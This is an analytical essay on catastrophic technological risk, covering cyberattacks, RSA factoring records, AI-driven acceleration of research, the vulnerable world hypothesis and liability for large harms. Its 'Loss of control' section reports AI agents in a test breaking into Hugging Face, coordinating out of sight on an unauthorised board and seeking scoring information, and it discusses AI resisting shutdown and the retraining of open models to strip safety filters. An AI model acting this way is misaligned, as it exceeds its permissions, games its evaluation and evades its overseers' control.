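Software can also break physical equipment. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges by making them spin at damaging speeds. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, though engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. An attack that destroyed large transformers across several countries would be far worse, because replacements can take years to arrive and water, food and medical supplies depend on electricity. Lohn therefore treats cyberattacks as a possible cause of disasters in almost every other field. But an attacker would have to defeat many different control systems and keep the power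 off for months while engineers worked to restore it. These incidents are weak evidence of how hard that would be, because none of the attackers were trying to do it.

### A lock that everyone shares

Computers all over the world also depend on the same mathematics. RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature from 1977, relies on the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. The owner of a key publishes the product and keeps the primes secret. Anyone who could find the primes could impersonate the owner, for example by forging the signature that computers use to check that an update is genuine.

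From 2020 until September 2026, the largest number anyone had factored from a public list of RSA challenges was 829 bits long. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition then factored an 862-bit number, according to *New RSA number factored* (2026). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, another AI company, factored an 896-bit one with the company's Claude model (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). The computation ran on graphics chips that would otherwise have been idle (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the records to faster engineering, with no new mathematics.

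The difficulty rises steeply with the length of the key. For the best known method on ordinary computers, the work grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to factor as Weis's number, and a 2,048-bit key about 35 billion times as much. The keys at risk are therefore those of 1,024 bits, which survive mainly in old equipment. In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found ways to factor these keys and forge signatures made with them using less work. The now-standard 2,048-bit keys remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

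Breaking 2,048-bit encryption keys would affect banks, governments and software companies everywhere at once. They could switch to other encryption methods, but updating every device would take years, and some old devices cannot be updated at all. Part of the harm would be permanent, because anyone who had recorded encrypted messages years earlier could then read them. The harm would still fall well short of devastation unless attackers used the broken keys to damage something physical.

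### From better information to more dangerous technology

Computers have increased control over energy since the early Cold War, when physicists used them to design the hydrogen bomb. They are now increasing control over biology too. Over about fifty years, laboratories had worked out the shapes of fewer than 200,000 proteins. By 2022, DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million, which helps biologists understand diseases and design drugs. In chemistry, a small American drug company experimented in 2022 with software it normally used to find safe medicines. It made a small change to the scoring, rewarding toxicity instead of penalizing it, and in under six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made the molecules, and poisons stay local for the reasons that limit all chemical weapons.

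In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues from cases like these that any deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". The same understanding often leads to both benefits and dangers, so nobody can acquire it and get only the benefits. For example, the quantum mechanics that physicists developed in the 1920s made possible the computer chip, much of molecular biology, and the atomic bomb. An AI system that greatly speeds up science would therefore also speed up the discovery of dangers, including some that people might otherwise have taken centuries to find or never found.

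Nielsen also doubts that safety filters on AI models can separate the two for long. A developer training a model to understand biology has a fixed target, because biological facts don't depend on what people think. But people have to agree on which facts the model should withhold, and they can change their minds. Nielsen gives the example of Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, so the model is very bad at generating human viruses. But they released it openly and warned that further training might undo the precaution. In an earlier test, a group that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to be much more helpful with dangerous biology.

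Both examples concern models that anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and refuse requests. Nielsen expects armies and rival companies to build unfiltered versions anyway. Whether they can depends partly on access to hardware, which is the best control point for advanced AI. Training one of the most capable models takes a very large number of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Controlling hardware works best before a model's release, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips and nobody can recall its files once thousands of people have copied them.

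Nielsen shows that deep understanding brings both good and bad uses, but not which are larger. He calls this an empirical question, and the record so far favours the good. Global life expectancy has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to over 70 now, largely because of the same sciences that produced the weapons. The balance also varies between fields, and some deep understanding is much more useful for protection than for harm. For example, Molina and Rowland's work on ozone chemistry led to a treaty that protected everyone, and the work is of little use to anyone planning an attack.

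The record so far is a weak guide to the risk of rare disasters. Physics benefits people every year, while most of the possible harm from nuclear weapons would come in a single war. The two bombs used in 1945 killed perhaps 200,000 people, a tiny fraction of the toll in the larger war scenarios. We would expect the benefits to have outweighed the harms so far whether such a war was never likely or we have avoided one by luck.

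Experts also have a mixed record of spotting dangers in advance. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction. Nielsen uses this to show that even outstanding scientists can miss dangers in nature. Some years earlier, however, physicists had correctly calculated that a hydrogen bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. Neither case shows how many undiscovered dangers there are. Nielsen's argument is strongest as a warning about speed, because if research moves ten times faster, people have a tenth of the time to notice and correct a mistake like the one about lithium.

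### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best recent evidence about speed comes from AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing staff and studying internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate uses an index that combines scores on many tests, mostly of tasks with clear right answers.

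*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*).

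Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. In the week the assessment appeared, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the threshold for AI-accelerated progress set in its own policy. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had reached the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

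Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better software, which adds growth at a rate *s*, and from more computing power, which adds growth at a rate *c*. If the total doubles while computing power grows as before, software progress has to rise to

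2(*s* + *c*) − *c* = 2*s* + *c*.

If *s* and *c* were equal at the start, software progress would have to triple. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra's simple model treats labour and experiments as equally important, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling progress therefore takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range for the start of the speed-up is 4 to 9 times. Her rough guess for today is 10 times, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

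This calculation greatly magnifies any error in the starting figure. With 1.4 instead of 2, and *s* and *c* still equal, software progress has to rise only 1.8 times and labour about 3 times. The staff estimate fits the higher figure, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. Cotra warns that if the speed-up feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic withheld the detailed analysis of possible bottlenecks.

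Faster progress in AI speeds up some sciences more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress, including new weapons, within a decade, with the largest gains likely in fields such as mathematics and computational biology. Drug development and particle physics would speed up less because their experiments are slow or expensive. A weapon that AI designed quickly would still need materials, equipment and testing, so the control points for plutonium and synthetic DNA would remain useful.

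The same work illustrates how acceleration would affect political decisions with a thought experiment in which the twentieth century happens ten times faster. Scientists would have tested an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

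### Loss of control

People could also lose control of AI systems. In the usual account, a developer builds a very capable system that pursues a goal its operators did not intend. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so the system might acquire them and resist attempts to shut it down. It could then cause planet-wide harm by the routes already described, such as releasing a pathogen, or by taking over infrastructure that people depend on.

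A common objection is that nobody would build AI systems with goals of their own. Nielsen replies that customers want assistants, trading programs and military robots that act for themselves, so companies can profit by building them. Others say that people would never hand over real power. Nielsen points to guided missiles, to the Soviet Dead Hand system for nuclear retaliation, and to the "flash crash" of 2010, when shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes as trading programs sold to one another. The last two examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to order a Dead Hand launch, and share prices recovered most of their losses the same day. But the examples do show that people will delegate fast decisions to machines when they fear that waiting would be worse.

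Nielsen thinks that people pay too much attention to loss of control. He sees it as one case of a broader danger, that AI gives great destructive power to whoever holds it. A system that always obeyed its owner could still help that owner build a weapon. One reader of his essay replied that AI systems might not need an exotic weapon, because if they already ran most robots and infrastructure, they could cut people off from basic supplies. Such a takeover would require very wide deployment, so it would probably leave more time to respond than a new pathogen would.

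A limited loss of control occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company's platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 700 of them worked together and did things none could have done alone (InfoQ, 2026, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved*). They seem mostly to have been looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test.

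The attack is good evidence that a leading company can fail to contain its own systems, but weak evidence that AI systems will try to take over, because the agents had a narrow aim and did no lasting, large-scale damage. Current systems also seem unable to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but adds that they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because models are improving so quickly, the July assessment is a poor guide to the risk in the following year.

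### Whether institutions will slow the effects

Some researchers expect AI to change the world slowly even if the models improve fast. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity. American factories took around forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals, courts and power companies are cautious about new tools for good reasons, and regulators often require that caution. On this view, society will have decades to find and fix most problems. It also implies that people can learn little about a model's effect on the world from its test score.

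This argument is strong for employment and economic growth, which depend on millions of organisations changing how they work. It is also a reason to think the takeover through infrastructure is less likely in the near future. It applies much less to harms that need only one laboratory or one group of attackers. Weis factored an RSA number without waiting for any institution to adopt AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, not in a product.

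Slow institutions also delay protection. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind the Slammer worm six months before the worm appeared, and a fix for the main flaw behind NotPetya three months before that attack. Both spread anyway because many organisations had not installed the fixes.

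## What happens when destructive technology becomes cheap

The danger from a technology depends on how much harm one user can do and how many people can use it. Only a handful of leaders can launch the nuclear arsenals that could kill billions of people. Almost anyone can light a match, but one arsonist rarely destroys more than a few buildings. Planet-wide harm would be far more likely if a technology were as destructive as a nuclear arsenal and as easy to use as a match, though nobody knows whether such a technology is possible.

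### How risk grows with the number of users

Suppose that *N* people could each cause a catastrophe alone, and that each has a chance *p* of doing so in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If a million people have the ability and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it, the risk is

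1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

On average there would be one catastrophe a year, but 37% of years would have none and some would have several. If only 1,000 people had the ability, the yearly risk would fall to about 0.1%.

| People able to cause it | Yearly risk | Risk over a century | Time until the risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 69 years |
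| 100,000 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% | 7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 8 months |

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used this formula to estimate how long a technological civilization might last. He put the current value of *N* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. A small group can be as dangerous as a large one if its members are more likely to act. Two leaders who each have a 1% yearly chance of starting a nuclear war create the same risk as 20,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each.

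To see how large *N* might become, Sotos counted scientists who had published on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Almost 180,000 names appeared on five or more papers. He acknowledged that far fewer people engineer organisms, so the count is a rough measure of how many might quickly learn to use a dangerous new method. Nobody has measured *p*, so the formula is better for comparing situations than for predicting a date. In the formula, even slow growth in *N* matters. If the group of 1,000 people in the table grew by 1% a year, the risk would reach 50% after about 207 years instead of 693.

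AI could itself add to *N*. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, treats a hostile superintelligence as one more actor able to end civilization. If it had a 5% chance of doing so each year, it would add as much risk as 50,000 people who each had a one-in-a-million chance. Sotos thinks the world will have that many capable people before it has such a machine. AI could also increase the number of such people by replacing skills that now take years to learn. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says AI reduces the talent, materials and time needed to create serious threats, but found no sign that it let individuals or small groups threaten society's survival. It warned that this finding might apply only to the technology of the time, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

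### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that people act independently, but one attack can inspire others, and a war can make many people more willing to act at once. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody would cause a catastrophe, while in the tenth each of the million people has a ten-in-a-million chance of causing one. Each person's average yearly chance is still one in a million, but the average yearly risk of at least one catastrophe falls from 63% to 10%. In the bad year, though, about ten people would act, and the world would face about ten catastrophes at once.

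Differences between people, by contrast, raise the risk. If 999,999 people would never cause a catastrophe and one certainly would, the average chance is again one in a million, but the risk is 100%. Sotos gives the example of someone who learns a dangerous technique specifically to end civilization. A low average among today's biologists is only partly reassuring, because a technique that becomes easy to learn may attract people who would never have become biologists.

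The calculation also assumes that one success is enough to devastate civilization. Bostrom compares two projects that each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the project produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape destruction, but if it produces a germ that can kill billions after a single release, he expects that somebody would destroy civilization within a few years. A weapon that kills a million people each time would have to be used successfully about 1,200 times to reach Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation.

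### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, "easy nukes", imagines that a bomb that could destroy a city is as simple to make as a school science project. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal, instead of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

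In Bostrom's thought experiment, where people can make nuclear weapons using batteries and glass, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If the government had closed physics departments, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered what it was hiding, and some would have worked it out. Police could have confiscated some of the batteries and glass, but not all. Extortionists, people seeking revenge and others who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's more hopeful version, the survivors leave the cities and live under strict surveillance. In the other, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another one.

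Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black one is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball by luck, since it has not been especially careful.

His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

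1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

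Civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true, by changing one of these conditions or developing an affordable defence against the vulnerability. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question and does not try to prove it, though he thinks the evidence gives nobody good reason to be confident that it is false.

### Four ways a world could be vulnerable

Cheap weapons are only one of the four types of vulnerability that Bostrom describes.

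| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Bostrom's imagined case | A real case that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | So many people can cause mass destruction that some of them will | "Easy nukes" | Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to get nuclear and biological weapons |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating capability | "Safe first strike", in which the side that attacks first survives | The early Cold War, before both sides could be sure of retaliating |
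| 2b | A great many people gain from doing something slightly harmful | "Worse global warming", with a rise of 15–20°C | Actual climate change |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends or expects | "Surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment turns the Earth into a strange form of matter | The fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the air |

Only the "easy nukes" scenario depends on people with very unusual motives. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Two governments that both wanted peace could then have gone to war because each feared the other was about to attack.

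Bostrom argues that ordinary greed could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He imagines a technology that saves each user a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world's people use it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half of them. Making people twice as altruistic, so that it took 2% to tempt them, would help only with technologies that save between 1% and 2%.

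Physicists have calculated that the chance of a strangelet accident is negligible, but their calculation could be wrong, as the one for the Castle Bravo test was. Bostrom counts such a disaster as bad luck only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even with perfect cooperation. If they knew of the danger and continued because they feared a rival would get there first, he attributes it to the rivalry.

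### Recipes for ruin

In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, Nielsen (2023) calls technologies "recipes for ruin" if they are simple, easy to carry out and catastrophic. Societies usually respond to new dangers as they appear, and more forcefully to worse ones, as they did when they adopted the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. Nielsen doubts that this is enough when a person needs only the right knowledge to make the technology. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because governments could deal with a few large manufacturers, but a recipe for ruin would have no such manufacturers to regulate.

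*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) argues that a simple recipe for catastrophe could exist even if it has never occurred in nature. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, while a person who understands chemistry can search where success is likely. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and a chemist who made a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows how a simple danger could stay hidden until people understood enough to create it, but it is not evidence that Earth has one.

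Nielsen also describes an opposing view, the *friendly world hypothesis*, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to develop capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even with today's policing and governance. This is not simply the denial of Bostrom's hypothesis. A world with a technology that gave civilization a one-in-three chance of collapse would not be friendly in any ordinary sense, but devastation would not be "extremely likely" either. The two hypotheses could also both be true, because Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15% of humanity and Nielsen's is the end of civilization.

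Neither hypothesis is easy to test, because both concern every technology that people might invent. An invention's danger also depends on what else exists. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes than in one without them. By 2026 Nielsen had concluded that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is vulnerable. He argues that the world has become more vulnerable since 1960, because bioengineering may now let smaller groups cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost. The first question is more useful to a regulator, who has to decide whether a particular rule lowers the risk without knowing what else will be invented.

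### How many people want mass destruction

Very few people want to destroy civilization. Terrorists with political aims have little reason to start a pandemic that would kill their own supporters, and governments can sometimes deter them or bargain with them. That leaves people who want destruction for its own sake, or who expect to be among a chosen few who survive. Nielsen acknowledges that many of them have been mentally ill and not especially competent.

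Bostrom replies that with enough people, somebody will do almost anything. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide, but he offers no data for this figure. Even if it is right, the danger depends on how many of those people are able to use the technology. If motive and ability are unrelated, then at one in a million, a technology that 10,000 people can use has only a 1% chance of being available to anyone in the residual, while one that a billion people can use would be available to about a thousand of them. Bostrom's reply is therefore strong for "easy nukes" and much weaker for anything that requires years of training. But *p* also includes accidents, which can happen even to careful researchers with good intentions.

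Aum Shinrikyo shows that a few competent people do want mass destruction. According to Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025), the cult began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated people in their twenties and thirties. It first predicted that a nuclear war would destroy most of humanity and spare its members. After it failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders began trying to bring about the disaster themselves. They worked on sarin and biological weapons, and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Most members didn't know about this, so the number who shared the aim was far smaller than the membership.

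### What past failures show

Despite its resources, Aum killed dozens of people at most, which is good evidence that mass destruction was hard in the 1990s. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is sceptical that it has been getting easier. He had never seen a data series showing the trend people often warn about, in which guns, germs and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage.

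Hanson quotes two people who had looked for a trend in how much harm individuals or small groups can do. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg compared weapons using an index of how many people they could kill. Lethality had risen extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles had about the same lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups do. Cost per death matters less to someone who steals a weapon, but stealing and using one is also hard.

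The record also limits how high today's risk can be. If the yearly risk were 63%, the chance of thirty years without a catastrophe would be about one in ten trillion. At 10% a year it would be about 4%, so a yearly risk much above 10% is unlikely. At 1% a year it would be 74%, so thirty years without a catastrophe is too short a record to distinguish a 1% yearly risk from almost none, although a 1% yearly risk means a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century.

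Past trends are also a poor guide to sudden discoveries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. Nobody could have predicted that by studying explosives before 1925. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was a senior military adviser to President Truman, said that the atomic bomb would "never go off". However, governments held all of this new power, so the example doesn't show that the next sudden jump will make individuals more destructive. Hanson is right that nobody has demonstrated a trend towards individuals being able to cause more destruction, but such a trend might become visible only after the first disaster.

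### States and the making of motives

Governments, not lone fanatics, have done most of the mass killing in modern history. Sotos cites the Soviet Union, where Stalin's security forces killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938, and says Stalin could not have done this in Switzerland because the killing depended on the state machinery he controlled. This history suggests that regulators should worry at least as much about governments as about private laboratories. It is consistent with Bostrom's argument, since his "safe first strike" scenario is about governments. Nielsen adds that rival states may keep the means to destroy the world without wanting to use them, because the threat deters attack.

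Governments may also create some of the people who want destruction. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed size and that totalitarian rule enlarges it. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, harsh surveillance intended to stop dangerous people could produce more of them. His main example is fictional, and he says the idea needs further research, but it is still a useful correction to calculations that treat *p* as a constant of human nature.

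How much it would help to reduce the number of such people depends on the technology. When few people have the ability and one success is enough, halving *p* roughly halves the risk. Bostrom expects a cut of only 5% or 10% for technologies that almost anyone can use, because nobody knows in advance how many people would have to act. It could be one person if each can kill everybody, or more than a thousand if each can kill a million. He treats each tenfold step in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. That covers log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 of a tenfold step, so over four steps the risk falls by

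0.3 / 4 ≈ 8%.

Bostrom agrees that background checks could be much more effective in the first few years after a discovery, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Regulators who wait until the technique is easy to use therefore lose most of the benefit.

### Whether anyone can map the dangers in advance

Ćirković also objects that inventions are not drawn at random from an urn, because each one builds on earlier ones. He argues that researchers could therefore map possible technologies, find the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares this to the way a good car mechanic can find a fault without knowing every part, because he understands how the main groups of parts fit together. Researchers already use patent analysis, expert surveys and computer models to forecast particular technologies, but nobody has anything close to a complete map.

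Critics can answer that the space of possible technologies is far too large to map. Ćirković replies that people have often called things impossible shortly before someone did them. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, thought that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Ćirković admits that such cases do not prove that a map is possible, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. The burden seems to belong instead to anyone who wants to rely on the map for safety, because one missing branch could be fatal.

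A partial map of dangerous technologies can still be valuable. Nobody predicted the Antarctic ozone hole, but biologists warned about mirror bacteria years before anyone could make them. Bostrom allows that people may get clues about a technology before they invent it. For example, he suggests discouraging work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier access to bomb material. However, a more detailed public map would be more helpful to someone looking for a weapon, and its makers would face Szilard's dilemma.

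Dangerous inventions might matter less if other inventions can counter them. Better vaccines or masks could make an engineered germ much less harmful, and faster research might produce them sooner. But the COVID-19 vaccines showed that much work remains after a defence is invented. Sotos also points out that an attacker can switch to a different germ, which may need a different defence.

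## Why markets and lawsuits supply too little safety

Hardly any company that works with a dangerous technology wants a disaster, and even a small accident can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. These incentives make most products fairly safe. They are much weaker for planet-wide harm, because most of the victims are not customers and a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

### When customers pay for safety

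After a plane crash, the public knows within hours which airline and which aircraft to avoid. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the scandal cost Boeing billions of dollars. Nielsen counts those losses as evidence that aviation safety works well. He once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make. The deputy said he would turn the passenger seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but airlines won't do it because passengers hate it.

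Aviation safety depends on regulation as well as markets. Governments approve every airliner design, and their grounding of the 737 MAX for about 20 months caused much of Boeing's loss.

In theory, well-informed customers can make lawsuits unnecessary. Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that people who know exactly how risky a product is will pay less for a risky one. If a toaster has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 fire in the buyer's home, an informed buyer will pay $5 less for it. The manufacturer therefore gains from any improvement that removes the risk for less than $5 per toaster.

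Nielsen argues that markets supply safety when an accident quickly harms the customers themselves and they can see what caused it. Markets tend to fail when the harm takes decades to show, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on other people, as with polluted rivers and carbon dioxide. Someone buying a toaster has little reason to pay $5 more to protect strangers in another country.

Nielsen expects many harms from AI to stay hidden in the models for a long time and to result from the progress of a whole industry, so that nobody can blame a single company. A company that designs drugs with AI will take credit for them, but he doubts it would accept responsibility if someone else built on its methods to design a dangerous protein.

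### When lawsuits can fill the gap

Victims can sue without being customers, so liability can cover some of the harm that markets don't account for. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or advance regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

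Liability works best when the people who create a risk understand it better than officials do. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), gives the example of someone cutting down a tree in the back garden, who can judge the danger to the neighbour's garage better than any official. Officials may know more when assessing the risk takes medical or ecological expertise. The developers of a new technology usually know most about how it works, which favours liability, but they may know little about its effects on the rest of the world. For example, university chemists, not manufacturers, discovered the danger of CFCs.

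The threat of a lawsuit also has to be credible. Someone with lung cancer may be unable to prove whether it came from work, X-rays or natural causes. Victims also have little reason to sue individually when harm is spread thinly. A loss of $1 trillion, divided equally among 8.2 billion people, is about $120 each, less than many lawyers charge for an hour. Victims in one country can sometimes sue as a group, but no court hears claims from the whole world's population. If courts hold only one polluter in four liable, damages of four times the harm would restore the right incentive, provided that polluters can afford them.

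Lawsuits are expensive. Shavell estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Lawsuits can still be cheaper than inspecting thousands of restaurants for sprinklers, but this saving matters much less for a technology with ten producers, because inspecting all ten would cost a tiny fraction of what a planet-wide harm would.

### A trillion-dollar accident

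The worst weakness of liability for planet-wide harm is that nobody could pay the damages. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 debt as a $30,000 one, because no court can collect the rest.

Suppose that a firm worth $50 billion runs a 1% yearly risk of an accident that would do $1 trillion of harm, and that a precaution would cut the risk to 0.1%. The precaution is worth

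(0.01 − 0.001) × $1 trillion = $9 billion a year

to society. The firm can lose only $50 billion, so to the firm it is worth

(0.01 − 0.001) × $50 billion = $450 million a year.

If the precaution costs $1 billion a year, society gets back nine times the cost, but the firm would lose $550 million a year by taking it.

| Harm from the accident | Yearly value of the precaution to society | Yearly value to the firm |
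|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $90 million | $90 million |
| $50 billion | $450 million | $450 million |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | $450 million |
| $10 trillion | $90 billion | $450 million |
| Collapse of civilization, including the courts | Higher still | Nothing from the threat of lawsuits |

The law professor Gabriel Weil wrote in Noema that once an accident is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm is.

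These figures assume that the firm must always pay for harm it causes. If victims had only an even chance of winning, the precaution would be worth $225 million to the firm. Under the negligence rule, a firm that took the precaution would owe nothing, so it would avoid the whole 1% chance of losing $50 billion. Avoiding that chance is worth $500 million, still only half of what the precaution costs. A firm worth $500 billion would have ten times as much to lose and would take the precaution.

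If a disaster destroyed the courts, nobody could bring a claim. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. A government guarantee would not help either, because governments could not pay for harm on that scale.

The people who run the firm would be among the victims, so fear for their own lives may make them more careful than these sums imply. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives reasons not to rely on this in the AI industry. Overconfidence is common in a young industry full of start-ups, and the company that most underestimates a danger is the most likely to go ahead.

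### Competing firms and competing states

Competition makes it harder for a careful firm to stay careful. If one firm spends $1 billion a year on a precaution that its customers do not value, a rival that skips it can charge less or release its product sooner. Similarly, a firm that does safety research pays the whole cost, while its rivals can copy the results. Trout adds that one company's serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company bears only part of the harm from its carelessness.

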